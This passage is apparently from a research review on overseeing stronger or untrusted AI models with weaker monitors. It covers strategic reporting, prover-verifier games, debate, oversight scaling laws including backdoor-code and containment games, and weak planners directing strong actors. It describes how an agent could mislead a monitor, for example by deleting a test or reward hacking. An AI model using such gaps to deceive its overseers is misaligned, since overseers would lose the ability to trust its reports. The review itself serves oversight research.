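The agent conveys less as its aims diverge from the developer's. The table would be the same even if both sides agreed perfectly on what "0.40" means. So the monitor may learn little from what the agent tells it, even if the assumption of shared meaning holds.

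The intervals also get longer in the direction the agent prefers. The message for the riskiest changes covers 13% of the scale, while the message for the safest covers 53%. A monitor therefore learns more when an agent reports something unwelcome than when it gives reassurance.

A bias of 0.05 causes a typical error more than twice that size. A developer who knew the bias was that small would do better to let the agent choose *y*, because the error would then be only 0.05. But while both players in the game know the bias exactly, developers don't know how far an untrusted model's aims differ from theirs.

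The game also fits a trained AI badly in other ways. The sender always picks the message that serves it best, but a language model may report honestly out of habit because its training rewarded honesty. Economists have extended the theory in this direction, for instance in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. The game also assumes that the receiver draws the right conclusion from every message. A weak monitor may instead take reassurance at face value and do worse than the table suggests. An agent's aims may also match the developer's on most questions and differ on one, which a single scale can't represent. The direction of the result is therefore more useful to a developer than the numbers.

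### When the monitor can check

The easiest assumption for a developer to change is that nobody can check the message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate approach, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which a sender can withhold information but can't falsify it. Suppose an agent can show the monitor a genuine test report or withhold it. An agent with a perfect report will show it. The monitor can then infer that an agent that shows nothing has a worse report, so an agent with the next-best report will also want to show it. The same reasoning applies down the scale, so the monitor can treat a withheld report as a sign of trouble.

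Similarly, if the agent has to account for every test that existed before the change, the monitor can assume that any test the agent leaves out was deleted. This inference works only if the monitor knows that the report exists and that the agent has it. In open-ended work, a monitor often doesn't know what an agent could have told it.

Checking can even make up for the lack of a common language. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal semantic communication I*, considered a user with limited computing power who wants help from a much more powerful server, although neither knows the other's language. The user tries interpreters, which are programs that convert its requests into signals and the server's signals into answers. It starts with the shortest, checks whether it is getting what it wanted, and moves on to the next if not, so it eventually reaches one that works, if there is one.

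The method depends on the user's ability to tell whether it is reaching its goal. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), a survey, explains that researchers imagine a referee who judges whether the conversation has succeeded, and call a party's ability to predict the verdict *sensing*. In some settings, no user can overcome the initial misunderstanding without sensing.

The search can be extremely slow. If the shortest working interpreter is 20 bits long, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, candidates of that length, and every extra bit doubles the number. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* calls this the "enumeration bottleneck". In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-Line Learning*, Juba and Vempala showed that for simple goals, a user can sometimes avoid most of the search by learning from each mistake. They also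 found that another kind of fast method depends on all the servers having been designed for a common belief. So two parties can succeed without common ground if one can check the result, but common ground makes the process fast enough to be practical.

A monitor and an agent that both use English have already done most of this search. If three terms in a summary each have two possible readings, there are only eight combinations to try. The two copies of Grok 3 that confused rows with columns had only two possibilities to distinguish.

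According to the survey, this theory assumes that the parties are "sufficiently helpful". To meet this condition, the server only has to respond usefully to some interpreter. A server that refuses to cooperate can make the search fail, but if the user's check is reliable, the server can't make the user accept a failure as a success, whatever its aims.

Developers can build such checks for some goals, for example by running the converted tests on code that should fail them. It is much harder to check whether a new design will be easy to maintain in two years, so the monitor again has to interpret messages it can't verify.

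### Training a model to be checkable

When no program can check a strong model's work, a developer can try to train the model to write explanations that a weak model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. A strong model, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and a weak model, the *verifier*, estimated whether each was correct. The researchers wanted the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions (*completeness*) and reject incorrect ones, even when the prover was trying to convince it (*soundness*).

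Training alternated between the two models. The verifier learned from known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated highly, which had to be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's next round of training so that it would learn to reject the incorrect ones.

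In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth as much compute as the prover. The researchers also tested whether people could follow the solutions, giving paid workers 45 seconds to judge each one. When the prover was trained only to get answers right, its answers were still correct but its solutions became largely unintelligible, and workers made nearly twice as many errors judging them. After the game, workers judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those it had written before training.

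Training the prover for legibility made it less accurate. It kept only about half the improvement that came from training for correct answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the difference as 60% versus 80%.

Training went less well when the capability gap was very large or absent. Results were similar for verifiers with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computation. With 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover of equal size can predict the verifier's mistakes too easily, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen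 training settings as the cause.

Encouragingly, solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to judge, even though people had no part in the training. But the problems were easy and had known answers, and the people judging the solutions had little time. In another version of the experiment, the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's approval, whether or not the solution was correct. After several rounds, people were no better at judging the solutions, although that test had design flaws. The benefit therefore seems to depend on rewarding correctness as well as approval.

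Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could make the solution readable. Kim and Lee built such a system, with Llama-2-7b as both solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. Their translator received no reward for changing the solver's answer, so training gave it no incentive to sacrifice accuracy.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b before training | 9.6% |
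| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Translator working from the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the older way | 22.3% |

This nearly removes the loss of accuracy, but there is less evidence that it makes solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, and report only that the translations became shorter and better organised. They also acknowledge that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover wrote its solution without reasoning first.

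Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it gives the solver's final answer. This is much weaker than the usual meaning, because the translation needn't describe how the solver reached that answer. For code, a translator might argue clearly and correctly that a change works without revealing that the agent had deleted a test to save effort. That would help a monitor find bugs but not misconduct. Anwar and colleagues propose a reward for informative reasoning, which is closer to what a monitor needs to find misconduct.

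### Debate in front of a weak judge

If a model may have a reason to hide a fault, a developer can give another model a reason to point it out. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The three researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

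Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like a consultancy judge. A monitor that questions an agent is in a similar position. In experiments with human judges, many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

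In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 arguing and four models judging. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy was a weak baseline, though, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

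Debate usually improved on the judges' unaided answers when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. It gave weaker judges little or no benefit when the debaters and the judge had the same information. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate on either kind of question. All the judges did best when they could read the article themselves, so a developer who can show the monitor the files should do that before arranging a debate about them.

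Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it had selected as correct. In consultancy, judges were about as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. When a second model argued against the answer, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers, but slightly more likely to reject right ones.

Later results help explain when an opponent is useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution and a second copy act as critic, free to agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem and the solution. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's average accuracy across correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself in the cases it judged correctly.

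| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain from critic | Judge checked, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7 to 14 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14 points | 88% and 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | 16 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | None clear | 82% and 31% |
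| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | None clear | 67% and 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken and tended to summarise its view instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed in the same pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But a large capability gap doesn't always prevent a judge from using a critic, since Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points although it could solve only one in eight of the problems itself.

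Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing. Letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference in preliminary tests, although follow-up questions had helped OpenAI's monitors learn what an agent had done.

In trusted monitoring, the critic might be another copy of the untrusted model and share its aims. Its objections would still be useful if they were specific. For example, if the critic objects that "the test for expired passwords is gone", the monitor can check the files, whatever the critic's motives. The critic's agreement would be much weaker evidence, because the monitor can't check why the critic raised no objections.

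The same concern applies to more cooperative formats. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened stronger judges' results. Only one of the two model pairs was suitable for this comparison. A weak judge may find an agreed solution easier to follow than an argument, but the agreement helps only if the strong models are honest.

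People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate and went from 51% to 49% among those who dealt with a single consultant. Even after a debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

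Among models that judged the same debates, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance) and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. These results aren't directly comparable with those for people, because the models knew most of the answers beforehand and had less room to improve. When instructed to hold true or false beliefs, the models also started near 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by 7 and 10 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve. However, a model that keeps an instructed belief may be following its instructions rather than failing to change its mind.

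Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time when it was correct and 8.6% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. A developer who runs several copies of one trusted monitor might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to let them discuss the case.

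All these experiments used models that had already been trained, whereas the original proposal was to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues say their paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) presents the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on a model's feedback. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge made debaters better at mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge's errors. So the judge's weaknesses remain a problem even when an opponent can point them out.

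### How success changes with the capability gap

Most of these studies compare a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success changes across a wide range of abilities, using four games between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. They gave each model an Elo rating, the system that chess players use, for each role in each game. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

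*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

An overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

They used the results to estimate the success of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose that overseers are rated 400 points higher than opponents of the same general ability, and that both ratings rise point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the final model is 800 points more capable than the trusted one. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 400 points succeed 50% of the time each and 25% together. Four steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each and 33%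 together, but eight steps of 100 points succeed together only 27% of the time. Without the overseers' 400-point advantage, extra steps wouldn't help.

The last column of the table gives the estimated success for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Whose rating rises faster with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
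| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group, together with other players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model hid in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI system in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fell further as the gap grew. The 51.7% estimate for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. Debate therefore only looks like an exception beside the other games, which random players almost never win.

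A stronger opponent wasn't always the main difficulty. In Debate and Wargames, opponents did about equally well whatever their general ability, but overseers with more general ability did better. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Overseers missed the working flaws of strong and weak opponents about equally often.

These games are far simpler than real oversight. The models were prompted to play their roles, and in Wargames another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made up the events and decided who had won. The nested estimates extend straight lines beyond the data, treat each step as independent, and assume that a model is trustworthy once its overseer has succeeded. The percentages are therefore not forecasts of how a coding monitor would perform.

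How a model's rating changes with its capability may be more useful to know than the percentages. Engels and colleagues expect the rating to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play a game at all, then rise and finally level off. They found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game. It would explain why Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate and why Kirchner and colleagues' smallest verifiers failed. Below some level of ability, a better explanation may not help an overseer. That level probably differs between tasks, so a developer would have to test for it on the work that the trusted monitor will check.

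## Giving instructions to a stronger model

A weaker party that directs a stronger model has less protection than a judge, which can refuse to approve a solution it can't follow, because the model starts work on whatever it took the instruction to mean. Researchers often divide such work between a *planner*, which sets goals, and an *actor*, which carries them out. In the coding example, the user is the planner and the agent is the actor, but a trusted model could also do the planning.

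Information can get lost when the planner leaves requirements out of the instruction, when the planner and the actor understand the current state differently, or when the actor reports its results in terms the planner can't check.

### Requirements that nobody states

The user who asked for converted tests probably also wanted them to keep their names, run about as fast as before and still check the same behaviour, but didn't say so. Suppose a task has ten unstated requirements like these, and the actor guesses each one correctly 90% of the time. If the guesses are independent, it has a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of meeting all ten. Stating five of them raises this to 59%. An actor that guesses correctly 97% of the time has a 74% chance with no further instruction.

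Real guesses are unlikely to be independent. An actor that knows a project's habits will tend to guess many requirements correctly together, so its chance of meeting all ten could be well above 35%, though never above 90%. A stronger actor should also guess better when a requirement follows from general knowledge, such as keeping tests fast, but its advantage is smaller when the requirement depends on one person's taste.

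*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu et al., 2025) tested whether models could meet personal preferences by having them write reviews for five named users. Each user preferred a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, which the prompt didn't mention. In two similar tasks, the hidden preference was a reading level or a style of mathematical explanation. GPT-5 earned only 40–60% of the available reward on these tasks.

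The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to write advice for a larger model before each answer, and rewarded it according to how well the answer suited the user. At first the small model made up preferences. By the end of training, GPT-4o mini earned 94% of the reward for length with the small model's advice, and GPT-5 earned at least 85% on all three tasks. Each user came up in about 90 training prompts, so the small model had plenty of chances to learn. It needed up to four times as much training when its own instructions didn't suggest that length might matter.

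Stating a preference wasn't always enough either. GPT-4o mini did worse with a prompt that listed every user's preferences than with the trained advisor, probably because it had to find the relevant entry and work out how to follow it. A user's one-time wish is even harder to meet, because no earlier score could have revealed it. The actor would have to ask, which the models in Shaikh and colleagues' tests rarely did.

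### Different pictures of the current state

A complete instruction can still fail if the planner and the actor disagree about the situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement in the puzzles Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, where an agent moves around a grid to open doors and fetch objects. The planner set a short-term goal, such as standing to the left of a box, and the actor chose the moves.

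When the planner handed over to the actor, both models received the same picture and filled in the same short form without seeing each other's answers. For Sokoban, the form asked for the number of boxes, the number of targets, the number of boxes on targets, and what was in the four squares around the player. A program compared the two forms and counted any difference as a *state mismatch*. This check works even if nobody knows the right answers. In one case, the planner reported a box directly above the player. The actor mistook that square for empty floor and moved up, which pushed the box against a wall.

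Mismatches were common even when one model played both roles. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of hand-overs, while a GPT-5.6 Sol planner and a weaker GPT-5.6 Terra actor disagreed at 61.9%. Most of these mismatches came from misreading pictures, since the rates fell to 9.6% and 9.4% when the models received the same information as text. A model's role also affected how it read the pictures. When Opus 5 read the same pictures repeatedly, its readings as planner and as actor disagreed 50% of the time, while its readings within either role disagreed less than 30% of the time.

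GPT-5.6 Sol then classified the failed runs. It found a mismatch in 85% of them, an actor that didn't pursue its goal in 31%, and a plain lack of ability in 8%. Mismatch alone, with an actor that did pursue its goal, accounted for 23% to 74% of failures, depending on the pair of models.

The 85% figure probably overstates how often mismatch causes failure. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed at 42% of hand-overs. If a run has five hand-overs and the disagreements are independent, 93% of runs would contain at least one mismatch, whether or not they failed.

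A controlled test by Li and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. They kept the picture, the goal and the actor the same and changed only the extra information the actor received. The helpful facts in that information came from Opus 5, which had looked at the same picture. Some goals were achievable, but when a goal was blocked, the correct action was to hand control back to the planner.

| Actor | Handed back a blocked goal, without and with facts | Made progress on an achievable goal, without and with facts |
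|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% and 94.5% | 69.9% and 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% and 91.0% | 39.2% and 90.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.9% and 84.8% | 48.7% and 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% and 29.2% | 32.2% and 80.9% |

Irrelevant text of similar length left GPT-5.6 Sol's objection rate for blocked goals at 0.4%, so the facts themselves made the difference. These results matter most for a weak planner, which is more likely to ask for something impossible. Without the facts, even GPT-5.6 Sol almost never objected, so a planner can't take a lack of objections as a sign that its instruction made sense. Assuming that silence means nothing is wrong is therefore as risky when directing a model as when monitoring one.

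Supplying correct facts throughout a run reduced mismatch between Sol and Terra from 61.9% to 7.3% and raised their success rate from 47% to 84%. The true gain in success may be much smaller. The paper describes this as a Sokoban test, but it gives the same starting figures for both games combined, and the same pair solved 75% of Sokoban puzzles without help in another test.

Planners rarely have a source of correct facts, so the researchers also tried showing both models where their forms differed and letting them discuss the differences before the next move. The pair's success rate rose from 75% to 87% in Sokoban and from 39% to 54% in MiniGrid. In four other tests of the method, on ordinary desktop tasks, the improvement was at most one percentage point. Discussion settled 98% of the Sokoban disagreements between Sol and Terra, but only 38% when only the actor could change its position.

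Two models can also agree on a wrong answer. In MiniGrid, a larger Qwen planner and a smaller Qwen actor were both trained to hold discussions. Discussion between them reduced disagreement by 11.5 percentage points, but about a third of that reduction came from an increase in cases where both models were wrong.

In every unequal pair that Li and colleagues tested, the planner was the stronger model, so their results don't show what happens when a weak planner misreads a situation that its actor sees correctly. Such a planner would have to accept the actor's corrections, but it may be unable to tell a correction from a persuasive mistake. If the actor is untrusted, it would be safer to have a program settle disputed facts wherever possible.

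### Results the planner can't check

When the actor stops, it reports back. In the puzzles, it chose from a few statuses, such as "achieved" or "stuck", and the game determined whether the task was complete. In the coding example, the actor reports "converted", but nothing automatically checks whether that's true. A planner that couldn't have done the work itself may have to judge the report mainly by how confident the actor seems.

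Shi and colleagues show how a planner could make better use of that confidence. They consider an actor that may be over- or underconfident and may also lean towards whatever its partner said last. If *p* is the probability that the actor's evidence supports, and *q* is the probability its partner last reported, the actor reports

½ + *c*(*p* − ½) + *λ*(*q* − ½)

An accurate actor has *c* = 1 and *λ* = 0. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a change is correct, but the planner has just put the chance at 30%. An actor with *c* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5 reports 60%.

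A planner can learn to reverse this distortion if it has enough past reports and a record of what turned out to be true. Shi and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the planner can recover the 70% exactly. However, the method depends on the distortion staying the same and the planner eventually learning the truth, so a user who never learns that a test is missing can't use it to correct the next report.

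### When the weaker model speaks first

The party giving instructions usually speaks first, which may be a disadvantage when that party is weaker. In the maze game that Davidson and colleagues used, o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini did better when o3 spoke first, and speaking order also mattered in pairs of models from different companies. GPT-4.1-mini adopted o3's conventions and o3 copied GPT-4.1-mini's style, so whichever model spoke first influenced how both described the maze.

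A partner's model family could matter as well as its strength. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did no better with GPT-4.1 than with a copy of itself, but it did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from its own family. An agent from the trusted model's own family might therefore be easier for it to direct than a more capable agent from another family.

The kind of disagreement changed with ability too. Strong models were more likely than medium-strength ones to trigger disputes about strategy or about how to describe the maze. Medium-strength models were the most likely to trigger disputes about facts, such as what a square contained. A weak planner may be able to settle a factual dispute by looking again, but it lacks the judgement to settle a dispute about strategy.

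Some models handled disputes well. Grok-3-mini, for example, challenged incorrect moves instead of deferring to weaker partners. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected one of Grok-3-mini's moves, Grok-3-mini restated what each of them knew about the map and asked again for agreement, and Gemini recognised its mistake. When an actor objects openly and shows its evidence, a weaker planner can check that evidence.

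Davidson and colleagues point out that people usually lead when they work with AI. They compare a strong model's task to that of a specialist librarian, who has to find out what a visitor really needs before looking for it. A developer could similarly ask the agent to restate a task and list what it is unsure of before starting. The maze game is only a rough guide to giving a stronger model instructions, though, because the two models had equal authority and each held half the map.

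### Small models that direct larger ones

With suitable training, a weak model can direct stronger ones well. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Orchestrator, to solve problems by calling on search engines, code tools and other models, including GPT-5. They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has difficult questions from many disciplines; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software functions. Orchestrator began as Qwen3-8B, so comparing the two in the table shows what training added.

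| Directing model | What it could use | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Average cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tools and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator | Tools and other models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | Tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Tools and other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 |

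Most of the improvement in the small model, Qwen3-8B, came from being able to call on stronger models, before any training in how to direct them. It passed much of the work to GPT-5. Training added another 6 to 8 points on each test and cut the cost by two thirds. A stronger model didn't necessarily direct others better. GPT-5 did worse when it could delegate, apparently because it relied too much on the weaker GPT-5-mini.

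The researchers trained Orchestrator by scoring its attempts at tasks. A failed attempt scored zero, and a successful one scored higher if it was cheap and fast and used the tools the user preferred. For tasks they had generated themselves, the researchers could check an attempt by comparing the final contents of a database with the correct contents. Orchestrator also received a written description of each model it could call, based on that model's performance on ten sample tasks, so some of the common ground was in place before the work began.

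When Su and colleagues replaced the familiar models with ones that Orchestrator had not met in training, it still did better than the other directors they tested, but its HLE score fell to 22.0%. The other directors that used models also scored lower with the new set, which didn't include GPT-5, so the drop may be due more to which models were available than to their being unfamiliar.

Bad direction can make a strong model perform worse. Asawa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini got 65% of tax problems right alone, 52% with an untrained advisor and 77% with a trained one. The untrained advisor lowered accuracy even though it only commented on a first attempt, which the larger model could have kept. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67% to 86%, although it had not been trained with that model. These figures are rough because the test had only 25 problems.

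The results were similar in coding. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of its tasks in an average of 19.1 steps. An untrained advisor that urged efficiency cut the average to 13.7 steps, but Gemini solved only 53% of the tasks. With a trained advisor, it again solved 61%, in 14.4 steps. Training made the advice, which had tended to be vague, more specific, such as suggesting a text search instead of listing the contents of folders.

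An advisor is useful only if it can supply something the larger model lacks. Advice on translating Kalamang, a language with very little written material, raised GPT-4o mini's score by 13 points but GPT-5's by less than 2. On ordinary mathematics problems, training an advisor for GPT-4o mini produced no significant improvement. As stronger models become more capable, a weaker model may have little to contribute beyond local facts and preferences, which a strong model can't work out for itself.

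### Stepping in during a run

A supervisor can also give direction while an agent is working. This depends on *directability*, a term from research on human teams for one partner's ability to influence what another does. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested it in a simulated back office where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervisor could let the action go ahead or replace it with another. The supervisor could step in only once per run and didn't know whether the run would fail.

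After an intervention, the agent continued without help five times from the same point. The researchers took its success rate across these attempts and subtracted its success rate when it repeated its original action instead, so a supervisor got no credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. They also deducted five points for each intervention. The table covers 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

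| Supervisor | Net score | Gain in failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs | Tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 points | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 points | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 points | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 points | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 points | 3 | 1,008 |

Gemini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, were the best supervisors, and the gap between them could easily be chance. They also reasoned the longest, which fits OpenAI's finding that monitors improve when they reason for longer. But five supervisors are too few to separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of other differences between the models.

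All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they differed mainly in when they stepped in and what they did. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points on the same runs when it could read each one to the end and was told that the run had failed. In live supervision, it tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent look something up, compared with 41–48% for the others. This left the later decision to the agent, which could repeat its mistake. The experiment removed most free text from the supervisors' actions, so they couldn't explain their interventions. An explanation might have made the early ones more useful.

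A correction at the wrong step can do harm. Canale and Soulis tested diagnosis after the fact on a run in which the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Most models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. One model instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent never succeeded after that. When the agent repeated its own action at that step, it succeeded in three of five continuations.

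None of this tests oversight of a stronger model. All the failing agents were small models that made honest mistakes, and 41 of the 62 failing runs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the DeepSeek supervisor was mostly correcting a copy of itself. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a more successful agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but 210 attempts produced only three consistent failures, none stable enough to use. Tests of this kind may therefore become harder to build as agents improve.

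### Which costs fall with training

Training on outcomes helped when similar situations came up repeatedly and a person or program could score the result. A weak model can then learn which stronger model to call, how to word advice so that the stronger model uses it, and what a regular user prefers. A planner can also learn to correct for an actor's usual overconfidence. This training takes a lot of feedback. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training an advisor on 200 examples could require 32,000 calls to the larger model.

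State mismatch also fell with a different kind of training. Li and colleagues trained models to imitate exchanges in which the planner and actor agreed or resolved a disagreement. For two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in Sokoban, mismatch before any discussion was 11% after this training and 35% after ordinary training for the two roles. This kind of training can teach a model to read a situation better, but a planner still won't know what is in a file it hasn't seen.

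Outcome training can't teach the actor about a wish that comes up only once, and it can't help when nobody can check the result. The score can also leave out requirements, just as an instruction can. If ten requirements matter and the score covers six, the actor still has to guess the other four. If it had a 90% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all four only 66% of the time. It may do worse if ignoring one of them raises the score. For example, deleting a failing test raises the score if the score depends only on whether the remaining tests pass.

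## Lessons from people supervising automated systems

A person has to decide the cases that a trusted model can't settle. Pilots have been in this position for decades, because a modern autopilot flies very precisely but someone still has to notice when it is doing the wrong thing. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied how this supervision fails, and many failures involve a loss of common ground between the crew and the machine.

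### What members of a team owe each other

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Clark's account of conversation to other kinds of teamwork. In one example, a patient's heart slowed in the operating theatre while the supervising anaesthetist was out of the room, and the resident's treatment then made it race. When the supervisor returned and remarked on the fast heart rate on the monitors, the resident replied that fast was better than slow. From that short answer the supervisor understood that the heart had first been too slow, and the two could start looking for the cause.

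Exchanges like this work because both people have accepted what the researchers call the *basic compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to work together. It commits each party to put shared goals ahead of some of its own, repair misunderstandings, acknowledge signals and tell the others before dropping out.

Suppose Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If a friend arranged this and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed, he may see her turn into side streets, decide she is lost and stop following. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may decide he now knows the way and drive on. If they had agreed directly, each would expect the other to signal before giving up. The compact therefore changes what each can infer from the other's driving.

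Team members also need common ground, and each must be predictable to the others and open to direction. Klein and colleagues observe that shared routines can make even inactivity informative. If a partner always responds to a certain problem and isn't responding now, the problem is probably absent. Developers make the same inference when a monitor raises no alerts and they take that as evidence that nothing is wrong.

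The group turned these requirements into ten challenges for designers who want automation to work as part of a team. The table gives the six that matter most for oversight and applies them to an untrusted model.

| Challenge | What the automation must do | What a developer can rely on from an untrusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic compact | Accept the team's goals, help repair common ground, and signal if it can't or won't continue | Nothing, because its intentions are in doubt |
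| Revealing status and intentions | Make its state, aims and next steps obvious | Only what someone can check |
| Managing attention | Point others to what matters without swamping them | Warnings that someone can check, but not the absence of warnings |
| Predictability | Act in ways that others can foresee | Its behaviour in situations like those already tested |
| Directability | Let others change its course | Limits that work without its cooperation |
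| Cost control | Keep down the effort that coordination takes | Limits on length and format that developers enforce |

By definition, developers can't assume that an untrusted model has agreed to the basic compact, just as Bob can't assume that Alice has agreed to lead him home. The model may be fully cooperative, but developers can't rely on that, or on what it reveals about its intentions. Predictability and directability depend less on good intentions, because developers can test how a model behaves and restrict what it can do. The group recommends *policies*, rules that limit a component whether or not it cooperates. A coding agent's sandbox works this way.

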